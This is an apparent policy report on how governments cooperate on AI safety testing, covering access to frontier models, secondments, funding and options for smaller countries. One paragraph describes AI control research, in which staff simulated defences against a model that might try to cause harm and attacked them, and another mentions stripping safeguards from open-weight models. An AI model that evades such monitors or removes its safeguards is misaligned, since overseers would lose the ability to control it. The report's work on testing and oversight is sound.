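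The fund also offers credits for using models through the developers' own services. These give researchers only what any paying customer gets.

A government that leads a research fund can't promise access to frontier models, because it doesn't own them. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders of a new research organisation expect that developers may share their newest models only with groups that have invested heavily in security. They add that a developer may be "entirely unable to share" if it is not the only one deciding who gets access. Anthropic was in this position during the US restrictions of June 2026.

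OpenAI argues that outsiders can do a lot without such access. It says companies are best placed for work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while independent teams can explore theory and unusual ideas at least as well. This division is convenient for OpenAI because it keeps the most sensitive research inside the company. But Irving came to a similar view after moving from Google DeepMind to the British government. At the time of the move, Irving thought that most worthwhile safety research belonged inside a developer. *Reflections on AISI* calls this "a bad take" and limits the companies' advantage to part of the work, such as research that needs very large training runs or full access to the internals of the most capable models.

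The institute's research on AI control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to, supports this view. No developer had such defences when the work began, so the institute's staff simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems. Independent researchers can therefore work on a defence before companies use it.

### What a seconded researcher can learn

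Britain's agreements with other countries mostly promise to consider staff exchanges. In such an exchange, a Canadian engineer might spend a year at the UK institute, on loan from Canada's. The engineer would probably learn how to tell a weak model from a faulty test, how much to spend on each attempt and how to write most of a report before the model arrives. Experienced testers carry much of this knowledge in their heads, and it is also the easiest kind to take home.

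Working in the same building would not by itself give the engineer a place on a particular test or access to its models and results. A developer that has agreed to show its model to the British government may object to including an official whom Canada still employs. Even if the developer agreed, its contract with the institute could bar the engineer from sharing the results with colleagues in Canada. Governments also normally reserve their most secret work for people who have passed security vetting, which tends to be easier for citizens and long-term residents. This requirement could exclude a visitor from tests related to nuclear or biological weapons.

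Export controls are another obstacle in the United States. The order of June 2026 also covered foreigners living in the country, so a British tester on loan to the US centre would have lost access to Anthropic's models, along with colleagues in London.

A placement at a developer could teach an official more about how frontier models are made. Anthropic offers paid residencies of six weeks to six months to established technical leaders, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). But the company chooses the residents and will probably require them to keep its secrets.

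### Hiring people and losing them

The quickest way for a government to acquire this knowledge is to hire someone who already has it. Irving, for example, had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI in 2024, according to *Why I joined AISI*. Within days of starting, Irving was helping to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, which developers made at that year's summit. An official without that background could have consulted the developers, but they were also the ones making the commitments.

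Higher pay helps to attract such people, and UK AISI also advertises "priority access to top models", so the US government's decisions indirectly affect recruitment. If the institute loses early access again, and for longer than it did in September 2026, it will find it harder to attract researchers who want that access.

An institute can also lose staff it recruited easily. In 2026 Irving announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and started Resolution, the non-profit whose founders expect developers to demand better security. Several members of the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, also left. Their departure may be one reason the project's second round did not take place.

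Resolution wants to raise an initial $100–150 million, roughly three to four times the value of the whole Alignment Project, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its main office is in Berkeley because the founders think science moves fastest when talented people work in the same building. The British government no longer decides what these researchers work on, but Britain still has some access to what they know. Some staff will work from London or Melbourne, Resolution plans to publish openly by default, and Irving still advises the institute.

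*Resolution (fka Sequent)* says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, that the organisation may make the shortage worse, and that it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Universities and public programmes such as Canada's will have to keep training beginners, and organisations with more money can then recruit the best of them.

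These few cases can't show whether a country such as Canada loses more researchers than it attracts. People also don't move only from poorer countries to richer ones. Chris Fall, the head of the US centre, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Governments everywhere have trouble keeping people whom companies and well-funded non-profits also want.

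For a country that is building up its skills, the risk of losing researchers is still probably worth taking. If Canada's 20 postdoctoral researchers all left after a year, the country would keep their published work and their supervisors, who could train the next group. Without the programme, Canada would have fewer people who could test a model or read someone else's results critically.

Grant terms can help keep researchers where they are. The lead researcher on an Alignment Project grant needs an employment contract with the host institution for the whole project, and the grant agreement ends if they move to another university. This gives a scientist in Edmonton a good reason to turn down an offer from California, but only for the year or two that the grant lasts.

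## What makes a partnership productive

Agreements between governments can produce nothing that anyone else can use, so a fair way to judge a partnership is to count only results that outsiders can check: tests run, faults fixed, papers and tools published, staff trained, and decisions changed. Signatures, summits and meetings don't count. By this standard, the 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States was productive within nine months, because the two countries' institutes had by then tested two models before release. The memorandum that Canada and South Korea signed in July 2026 will count as productive once their institutes produce such results under it.

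This standard misses secret work, which may include the most valuable findings. It also favours papers over changed decisions, which are harder to count because an official who cancels a purchase after reading a test result rarely announces the reason.

Partnerships appear more likely to produce results when five conditions are met. The partners have staff who can use what they receive, and each partner offers something the other lacks. The model's owner accepts the partners' security measures. The partners have a funded task that ends in a named product, and their arrangement can survive a change of government.

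### Staff who can use what they receive

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named the first condition in *Absorptive Capacity*. They defined absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that it depends largely on what the company already knows. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than those who didn't, partly because they better understood the underlying concepts.

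In their view, a single expert is not enough. A company can rely on a "gatekeeper" who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues, but the colleagues need some background to understand the explanation. Similarly, if the UK institute sent a partner the full record of a simulated cyberattack, one good engineer could read it, but the officials who have to warn power companies would also need to understand it.

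Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a company could simply buy this ability, because new staff take time to learn its particular needs and routines. The UK institute is a partial counterexample. It hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was testing models within months. But it was a new organisation with few routines to learn, so an old ministry that hired the same people might have got less from them.

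The most worrying part of the theory is "lockout", in which a company that doesn't invest early in a fast-moving field may never catch up. It doesn't recognise signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to start, and starting late costs more because it has less knowledge to build on. A government without evaluators could be in this position without knowing it. However, most safety institutes started from very little after 2023, and a newcomer can now use their free software and guidance, so lockout from testing looks avoidable, at least for a government that wants to start.

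*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that skills can matter more than equipment. It examined twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. In one of them, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria contributed ultrasound scans of fetuses to a study led from Barcelona. The study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, but the African partners lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to run the evaluation themselves. Ten of their clinicians and researchers became co-authors for collecting images, but none designed the study or analysed the results.

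### What the institutes have to work with

Published figures on safety institutes are patchy, and some come from weak sources. The Canadian budget is from the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, and the Australian one is from a blog, hey.paris. The American figure is from *US AI Safety Institute* on Longterm Wiki, an aggregator. The numbers for Singapore and South Korea come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsourced briefing. That briefing also puts South Korea's budget at 10–20 million won a year, which would barely cover one engineer's salary, so the table omits that figure.

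| Body | Money | Staff | Legal power over developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | £100 million, period unclear | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| US centre | About $10 million at its founding | – | None |
| EU AI Office | – | More than 125, including 36 in the evaluation unit | Can demand information and models, and impose fines |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | – | None |
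| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million | – | None |
| Singapore's institute | S$10 million a year | – | None |
| South Korea's institute | – | More than 30 | None |
| France's institute | Draws on four existing public bodies | – | None of its own |
| Kenya's institute | No dedicated computing power on public record | A permanent team | – |

AI safety institutes have lacked legal power from the start. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the American think tank IAPS, lists this among the features that the first British, American and Japanese institutes shared.

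An institute's budget is a poor guide to its output. Singapore's institute reportedly has about £6 million a year, yet it ran models in all three of the Network's joint exercises. France's institute looks small because its resources belong to its members. One member, the national measurement laboratory (LNE), reports that it had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems when the institute opened (LNE, 2025).

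A small institute can also afford many useful tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a public ranking of AI agents spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, the 2,808 main runs of the Network's exercise on leaks and fraud (156 tasks in nine languages with two agents) would have cost around $5,200. This is only a rough estimate, because the same article found that the cost of identical tasks could vary 33-fold depending on the software around the model. It also excludes pay for the people who check translations and grades, which may exceed the cost of computing.

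In 2026, the French institute advised starting from the decision that a test will inform, which helps in choosing among such tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the French institute also asked evaluators to report the limits of what they did.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a power company may let an AI agent handle its maintenance records, and would refuse if the agent acted unsafely in more than one task in ten. The testers run 50 tasks and see no unsafe action. If the agent's true failure rate were 5.8% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 5% (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The regulator can therefore decide after about $92 of computing, provided the tasks resemble the real work. If its limit were one task in a hundred, the testers would need about 300 tasks without a failure. Two institutes planning a joint project could use the same reasoning to drop tests whose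 results would not change either government's decision.

### Something the partner lacks

Cooperation is easier to sustain when both sides gain from it. When the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1, one contributed private hacking tasks and the other contributed specialists from the security agencies. In the Network, Kenya contributed knowledge of Kiswahili and local fraud. According to Adan and colleagues, it was one of only two members outside the leading institutes to write new tasks for the agent exercise.

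A country can supply what its partners lack and still depend on them. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority (control over what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (control over computing power, data, funding and access to models). The leading institutes had both in every joint exercise. Four other institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, and of these only Kenya's ran no models. Others controlled the software and scoring rules used for Kenya's tasks.

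Lack of money does not fully explain this, because Canada is rich and also has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether the two countries chose this role. Kenya may have preferred to spend its staff's time on the part nobody else could do.

In the African projects, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. A more informative finding is that some teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure with few resources. For one study, Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, paid for by an American foundation. A South African team used university hardware and some rented machines, with no outside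 funding.

A partner without that control can still help produce a good report, but it is not independent, because it cannot repeat the test when the next model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. Thousands of runs cost around $5,200, so the Network could afford to try this with open-weight models.

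### Security and a named product

To get access to closed models, partners need security that the developer accepts, as ENISA's talks with Anthropic showed. Yet good security did not protect the UK institute's access in September 2026. Most of the Network's joint work on open-weight models needed no such arrangement. Such security is therefore worth its cost only to an institute with a realistic chance of getting access to a closed model.

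Partnerships have a better record when they fund a specific task and name what it will produce. The British and American institutes delivered more joint tests in 2024 than they had promised. The Network completed its planned guidance in July 2026, with contributions from Australia's new institute, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Promises to "explore" staff exchanges are much harder to check, because governments can keep exploring them indefinitely without exchanging any staff.

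Small sums can start larger projects. In 2024 a British scheme gave researchers in Britain and France money to prepare joint bids for EU funding. Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026) reports that two participants, Coventry University and France's atomic energy commission, went on to win €2 million to study pollutants from hydrogen equipment. The organisation that ran the scheme chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

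Funding for a named product tends to end when the product is finished. All twelve African projects relied on temporary resources. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, had to combine computing power from five short-term sources. Developers release new models every few months, so if nobody can afford to repeat a test, its results soon cover only models that few people use. Partners probably need a specific task to get started and several years of funding after that.

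### A footing that survives a change of government

American participation outlasted the change of president. The centre that replaced the original American institute still tests models, and NIST published the Network's shared conclusions on evaluation in 2026. But the new administration did change what the centre was for. In recommending that Australia give its own institute a firmer basis, hey.paris overstates this change by saying that the original American institute "collapsed because it existed at executive discretion".

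Britain's experience suggests that political support can partly substitute for legal protection. A Conservative government founded the UK institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, though with a narrower scope, even though no statute protected it. A law would give an institute more security, but it would not by itself oblige a president to let the institute share its results with foreigners.

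### What Switzerland and Britain lost outside Horizon

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a legal basis and a budget of more than £80 billion, both of which run from 2021 to 2027. Countries outside the EU can pay to become associates, whose researchers compete for most grants on the same terms as those in the EU. Switzerland and Britain both lost this status for political reasons. The EU excluded Switzerland in 2021 after talks on a broader treaty failed, and Britain was outside the programme from 2021 to 2023 while it negotiated its return after Brexit.

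Both governments replaced the money. Britain promised to pay for any grant that its researchers won. Swissinfo reported that Switzerland set aside CHF625 million in one year for Swiss scientists in Horizon projects. The Swiss national science foundation also created its own versions of the European Research Council's (ERC) grants for individual scientists.

Leadership was harder to replace, because British organisations could join large collaborative projects but not coordinate them while Britain was excluded from the EU's research programmes. The UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024* gives Britain's share in these programmes before, during and after the exclusion.

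| Britain's share | Peak | 2023 (outside) | 2024 (readmitted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Horizon funding | 16.0% (2015) | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Funding for basic science and training | 21.2% (2014) | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Funding for collaborative projects | 13.4% (2015) | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Coordinators of collaborative projects | 12.4% (2015) | Not eligible | 5.6% |

Exclusion cannot explain the whole fall in Britain's share, which began around 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum, when British researchers still had full rights. By 2020 Britain supplied only 2.7% of coordinators. In its first year back, its overall share returned to roughly its level at the end of the previous programme, just before exclusion, but did not recover what it had lost in the years of uncertainty before that. The figures for 2021 to 2023 count successful applications instead of signed grants, so they are not strictly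 comparable with the others.

British bids were at least as good during the exclusion as before it. Their success rate peaked at 19.6% in 2022. But the share of proposals with a British partner fell from 33.2% in 2016 to 19.0% in 2023. British researchers were applying less often, or foreign colleagues were inviting them less often, even though the British government guaranteed the money.

After the post-Brexit hiatus in EU research funding, Britain's individual researchers recovered fastest. By 2025 Britain ranked first in the EU's main scheme for training and mobility and second in ERC grants, according to Science|Business' *Following a post-Brexit hiatus, UK researchers now lead MSCA and ERC funding* (2026). Collaborative projects took longer because they need long preparation and because, according to Universities UK, uncertainty had "severely impacted" relationships. In July 2025 the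 Russell Group of large British universities estimated that Britain was at 60–70% of its past performance in collaborative projects, according to Science|Business' *UK at 60-70% of past performance in Horizon collaborations, says Russell Group*. One of the new projects brings €10 million and access to European AI supercomputing resources through the University of Edinburgh.

Switzerland's losses were similar. The technical university in Lausanne recorded fewer European collaborations, according to ACA's *Swiss non-association to Horizon Europe and Erasmus+*. The quantum technology company ID Quantique opened a branch in Vienna to keep its access to Horizon, according to SwissCommunity's *Swiss researchers fear isolation*. But the substitute grants seem to have worked for individuals. Swissinfo found early on that only one winner of an ERC grant for younger researchers had left the country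 to keep it. Swiss institutions still took part in 1,310 joint projects with German ones in the calls from 2021 to 2024, according to the Swiss research ministry's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (SERI, 2025). Swiss researchers have been able to coordinate projects again since Switzerland was readmitted in 2025.

Partnerships can weaken before anyone formally ends them and can take years to rebuild, a finding that is useful for AI safety. A shorter interruption, such as the UK institute's in September 2026, may do less damage if partners believe it won't happen again.

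The comparison with Horizon fails because the partners share different things. The EU owns Horizon's money, so it can promise grants to associated countries, and if Switzerland loses those grants, its government can fund Swiss scientists instead. A partner government cannot buy a substitute for a closed frontier model if the company or the US government refuses access. Even in Horizon, the EU keeps some research from associates. It closed 18 of 1,163 topics to Britain in 2023 and 2024, and the most sensitive AI models resemble those topics more than the rest of the programme.

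### CERN and who owns the machine

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, comes up often in proposals for governments to do AI research together. Its member states pay in proportion to their net national income, averaged over recent years. Three members with incomes of €3 trillion, €1 trillion and €500 billion would cover a €900 million budget by paying €600 million, €200 million and €100 million. Each would still have one vote on the governing council.

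Scientists don't have to come from a member state to use CERN. Their university or laboratory joins the international team behind an experiment and contributes to the cost of its equipment. Committees judge proposed experiments mainly on scientific merit. The United States has never been a member, yet American physicists are one of the largest groups of users. Members get better access to staff jobs and industrial contracts, among other advantages. Countries can also lose access for political reasons, as Russia did in 2024 when CERN ended their cooperation because of the war in Ukraine.

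CERN can be this open because its members own the accelerators, and because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Frontier models have obvious military uses and belong to private companies, which would lose money if they published everything. The safety institutes can't vote to let a Kenyan scientist use a model that belongs to Anthropic. An accelerator also stays useful for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

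The payment rule would be easier to copy than the access rule. Kenya's economy is about one five-hundredth of the combined economies of the Network's members, so its share of a joint testing centre's £20 million annual budget would be around £40,000. The United States would pay nearly half and would probably expect more influence than one vote. The centre could test open-weight models for all its members, but to test a closed model it would need the same permission that each institute needs now.

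### Ability before membership

The countries in the Network produce more evaluations than most others, but this doesn't prove that membership made them capable, because governments tend to invite partners that can already contribute. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed making this a rule. Countries with established institutes would be core members with full decision-making powers, and those just starting would be associates with access to selected resources. Under that rule, core members would outperform associates even if membership had no effect.

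A better comparison would follow members and similar non-members over time. Suppose the average member ran two evaluations in the year before it joined and ten a few years later, while similar non-members went from two to seven. Membership could then explain about three of the eight extra evaluations, and the other five would probably have happened anyway. But with only ten members in the Network, one unusual country could change the result. Singapore would also be hard to match with a similar non-member.

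Horizon partly avoids this problem because Switzerland and Britain lost their places for reasons other than a lack of ability. Their experience is therefore fairly good evidence that membership helps countries with strong research, but it provides little evidence about whether membership could build such strength in a country that starts without it.

The Alignment Project could provide a cleaner test. The fund turned down 41 of the teams on its shortlist. If the funders kept their scores, researchers could compare teams just above and just below the cutoff after two years to see which had published more, trained more people or built tools that others used. The comparison would be imperfect because the funders used different criteria and some rejected teams will have found money elsewhere. In a future round, the fund could choose by lottery among applications that its experts rated equally.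 If more countries qualified for the Network's training than it had places for, it could also draw lots to decide who went first.

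## Which countries gain least and what they can do

The Network had ten members at its founding in 2024 and still had ten in 2026. One of them is the EU, so together they represent 35 countries with roughly 1.2 billion people. India, which is not a member, has more people than those 35 countries combined.

| Region | Members | Part in the Network's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | Britain, the EU, France | Britain coordinates the Network and has tested unreleased models |
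| North America | United States, Canada | The United States chaired the founding meeting and has tested unreleased models |
| East and South-East Asia | Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Singapore ran models in all three joint exercises |
| Oceania | Australia | Ran models in two exercises |
| Africa | Kenya | Wrote fraud tasks and contributed Kiswahili |
| Latin America | None | None |
| South Asia | None | None |

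As far as published reports show, Britain and the United States are the only members that have tested models before release. Others may have done so privately.

Other forums leave out different countries. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), reports that five of the eleven were Latin American and the rest were rich countries. None was African or South Asian. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final. The Network, by contrast, includes Kenya but no Latin American country. Natorski (2025) writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums.

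### Absence, weak influence and dependence

Brazil is not a member of the Network, so it has no representative when members compare results or choose their next subject. Kenya is a member, but other institutes have controlled the software and scoring rules for the tests it helped to write. Britain has plenty of influence, but it depends on access to models that the US government can interrupt, as it did in June and September 2026.

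Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. If Brazil joined the Network, it would get training and early drafts of guidance, but no right to access closed models, because the Network owns none. If Kenya led part of the next joint exercise, it would gain influence over the tests, but these mostly use open-weight models. Britain would depend just as much on American companies whatever position it held in the Network.

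Some countries outside the Network are developing their own AI rules. Schwab and colleagues found that Nigeria, like Kenya, is drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

### Who gains from the exchange

Some critics argue that poorer countries supply languages, data and legitimacy while others keep the models and set the agenda. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026), which is partly about Latin America, warns that middle-income countries could get stuck in low-value roles, such as hosting data centres without a say in governance, labelling data for low pay, or importing applications that drive out local firms.

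In a Chatham House collection by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024), the Zimbabwean scholar Arthur Gwagwa argues that AI systems must embed the values of historically oppressed people, and the Kenyan researcher Kathleen Siminyu writes about AI that communities build. According to Schwab and colleagues, Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji have documented how international AI governance sidelines poorer countries' priorities. Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most practical way to counter this.

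The charge is partly right about the Network. Kenya contributed language skills and fraud tasks that no other member could easily have supplied. The members published the questions from the language exercise, so any developer can use them to improve a product and sell it in Kenya. Kenya's membership also supports the Network's claim to include countries at all levels of development, though no other member is a poor country. Britain leads the drafting of guidance, so it has more influence than Kenya over what the members treat as good practice.

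The complaint that others keep frontier models to themselves applies more to the companies and the US government than to the Network's richer members. Japan, Canada and Australia have no closed frontier models to withhold from Kenya.

One reply to the critics is that wider access makes leaks more likely. Suppose again that each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a document. If the Network doubled in size and an institute sent a secret result to nineteen partners instead of nine, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 17% to 32% (1 − 0.98¹⁹). This is a good reason to keep results on unreleased models within a small group, but it hardly applies to the joint exercises, because nearly all the models in them were already public.

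Another reply is that small members gain methods they could not have developed alone. Kenya's team worked with people who had already spent months finding out why two tests of the same model disagree, and it can apply what it learned to any model. But the Network has since published much of the advice and the UK institute's software is free, so Nigeria can now get a good part of this benefit without joining, though it would miss the practice and personal contacts that come with membership.

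Kenya could improve its terms by keeping some of its work private, as the UK institute does with some hacking tasks. If Kenya held back half of its next set of Kiswahili questions, a developer or another institute that wanted to test a model on questions that were not in its training data would have to ask Kenya to run the test. Kenya would then have something to trade, and it would get the results first.

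### Five options

Countries outside the leading group have at least five ways to improve their position.

| Option | Cost | Likely gain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study open-weight models | A small team and perhaps £140,000 a year for computing | Skills, and knowledge of what attackers can already use | The models trail the frontier |
| Use law and market access | Legislation and a competent regulator | Documents, incident reports, possibly tests | Developers can leave a small market |
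| Specialise in a scarce skill | From one small team to hundreds of millions of dollars | Something to trade for access | Partners may find a substitute |
| Bargain as a group | Less freedom to make separate deals | More weight with companies and Washington | Washington can tempt members away |
| Own a frontier developer jointly | About $600 billion over four years | Models that outsiders cannot withdraw | It needs American chips |

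### Studying open-weight models

A government can start working on open-weight models without anyone's permission. In late 2026 the best of these were Chinese and trailed the best closed models by some months. Earlier that year, a comparison by the UK institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, as it did between Kimi K3 and the best American models in the simulated network attack.

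The computing is affordable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. At an assumed price of £2 per chip per hour, running them all year would cost

8 × £2 × 8,760 hours ≈ £140,000.

For that money, a team in Nairobi or Bogotá gets deeper technical access than most developers of closed models give anyone. The team can inspect the model's internals, train it further and remove its safeguards. Nobody can withdraw a copy the team has already downloaded, so this option also reduces dependence.

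Such a team could give its government useful warnings. Criminals can download the same open-weight models the team tests and run them without any company monitoring their use. The tests therefore show what a local bank has to defend against now, though not what it will face when the next closed model comes out.

New open-weight models may also stop appearing. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Chinese companies seem to be giving up publishing their models openly, and argues that companies just behind the frontier will find it harder to keep up as the cost of chips rises. Moonshot's plan to publish the weights of Kimi K3 is evidence against the first claim, but it was only one company's decision. If publication stopped, teams could keep practising on old models, but their warnings would soon be out of date.

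### Using law and market access

Many countries have written rules for general-purpose AI, but few of these rules bind the companies that build it. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, for rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

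Almost all the bodies that evaluate models in these jurisdictions lack the power to act on what they find. The prohibitions cover how people use AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities usually have to wait until somebody causes harm.

Whether a smaller country needs its own law depends partly on how far the EU's rules reach. Schwab and colleagues present two views. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation, because producing two sets of documents is cheap. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the Code ends up applying it worldwide because making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

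Chile may benefit from safer models without passing a law, but it may have to pass one to see the evidence that they are safer. A modest law could require developers to give Chile's regulator the same risk assessment they have already prepared for EU regulators. This would take developers little extra work, so they would have little reason to leave the market, although they might object to sharing confidential details with another government. Demanding to test the model in Santiago would be more useful but much riskier, because developers might leave such a small market. Chile would also need qualified testers.

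### Leicht's criticism

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers are wrong to expect much from regulating frontier AI development. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, regulation by these countries never constrained that development much and is now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, the US government treats control of American AI as a strategic necessity, and technology rules now attract too much political attention for EU rules to spread quietly to other countries. Leicht would rather have middle powers govern how people use AI.

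Leicht worries more about self-sufficiency. Leicht expects that governments afraid of losing access will favour domestic AI, first in public procurement and then through barriers against American products. Companies in those countries would then pay more for worse tools and become less competitive, so they would need protection too. As protection spread across industries, the country would become harder to reopen. It might still grow, but it would have little that the leading countries wanted to buy. Leicht calls this position the "permanent periphery".

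South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later succeeded in world markets, but Leicht argues that they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. A European country with an ageing population would be trying to catch up with an American AI industry that is speeding up, because better models help build the next ones.

Leicht recommends that middle powers secure access to frontier AI, use it well and become hard to replace, rather than pursue self-sufficiency. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

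Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes a position between self-sufficiency and reliance on the United States. Middle powers would pool the things that need scale, keep control over how they use AI, and commit to buying from one another. They would concentrate on regulated fields such as health care, transport and telecommunications, where reliability and control matter more than price. Shared procurement would give each supplier a larger market than its own country, which answers part of Leicht's objection. But China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation, as Brookings acknowledges, and the pooled services would still need a capable underlying model.

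Schwab and colleagues give a more limited answer. They accept that middle powers acting alone can't write treaties that bind frontier developers, but think they can set up the systems such treaties would need, such as channels for reporting incidents. They also think countries can close many gaps in their own laws before governments agree on which abilities to prohibit. This seems right, and it fits with much of what Leicht recommends, because a country can require incident reports and still buy American models.

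The events of June 2026 are a problem for Leicht's strategy. A country that runs its hospitals and tax office on an American model has more to lose when Washington switches it off. Leicht knows this. In an interview with Reed (2026) a week after the June order, he described every alternative to owning a frontier model as a bet that something else will work out.

The advice also offers little to the poorest countries. Leicht writes mainly for advanced economies and says low- and middle-income countries usually have no strategic assets to misuse. Nigeria first needs to get into the meetings where others set the rules, and advice on using an existing strong position doesn't help with that.

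### Specialising in something scarce

Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* recommends finding a "bottleneck", a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects. The clearest examples are in the chip supply chain. American developers depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and companies in Japan and South Korea, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

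Controlling these bottlenecks did not protect the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order covered their users along with all other foreigners. No government is known to have threatened to hold back chips or machines in response. Such a threat would hurt the country's own companies, and it would be hard for South Korea or Taiwan to make because both rely on the United States for their defence. A bottleneck may be more useful in negotiations about future access than in an emergency.

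Countries can also offer data centres in exchange for access. In the interview with Reed, Leicht suggests that middle powers contribute them, along with manufacturing and other inputs, to an American-led supply chain. Modern Diplomacy's warning applies here, because a country can easily end up paying for the electricity without gaining any influence. A government should negotiate access for its safety institute before construction starts, since the developer will have less reason to grant it afterwards. The contract would still be worth little without the US government's agreement.

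Singapore is the usual model for a small country. Atlas Institute (2025) explains that Singapore's small size and tropical climate make it a poor place for large-scale computing, and that it concentrated on later stages of the AI industry instead. Its 2023 national strategy came with $743 million. Its influence on safety testing cost much less, since its AI safety institute reportedly has S$10 million a year.

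A poorer country could specialise even more narrowly. Kenya, for example, might become the place to test AI agents for mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili and other East African languages. It would need a few engineers, reviewers who speak the languages, and some years of steady funding. In return, it would probably gain a leading role in joint exercises and paid work from developers that sell in the region. But developers might not care enough about these users to pay, or AI might become good enough at the languages to replace the reviewers. The Network's exercises showed that automated judges were still unreliable in Kiswahili in 2025, so Kenya has had some time to develop this specialty.

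### Building a jointly owned developer

Only a country that owns all or part of a frontier model can be sure of access to its internals. Belfield estimated what ownership would cost. The "generations" in the table are rough labels based on OpenAI's naming, and they may not match the products that companies have since sold under those names. The amounts are in 2023 dollars, and those for the later generations are predictions.

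| Generation | One training run | The computing cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | More than $1 trillion |

In a newer estimate from June 2026, Leicht wrote that a group of allied democracies could build a competitive frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. On this estimate, the cost had risen to around $600 billion by December 2026, which is within the range Belfield predicted for a GPT-7-generation cluster.

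Leicht's plan calls for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a training run of 100 days would come to

3 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁸ operations.

Belfield thought that the largest training runs could reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. A run of that size would take these chips more than a year at the assumed speed, though better methods could reduce the computing needed. Even with $600 billion, the project might still be behind its American competitors.

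Leicht's group consists of Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Their economies together produce roughly $35 trillion a year, so $150 billion a year would be about 0.4% of that. If they divided the bill by size of economy, Britain would pay around $17 billion a year. Its November 2026 budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

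The group could afford this, but Leicht thinks it probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear customers. The United States could refuse to export the chips, or cut off the AI coding tools that engineers would need until they had built their own. It could also retaliate in other ways, such as imposing tariffs or reducing intelligence cooperation. Washington restricted Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, so it would have little reason to help foreigners build a similar model outside its control.

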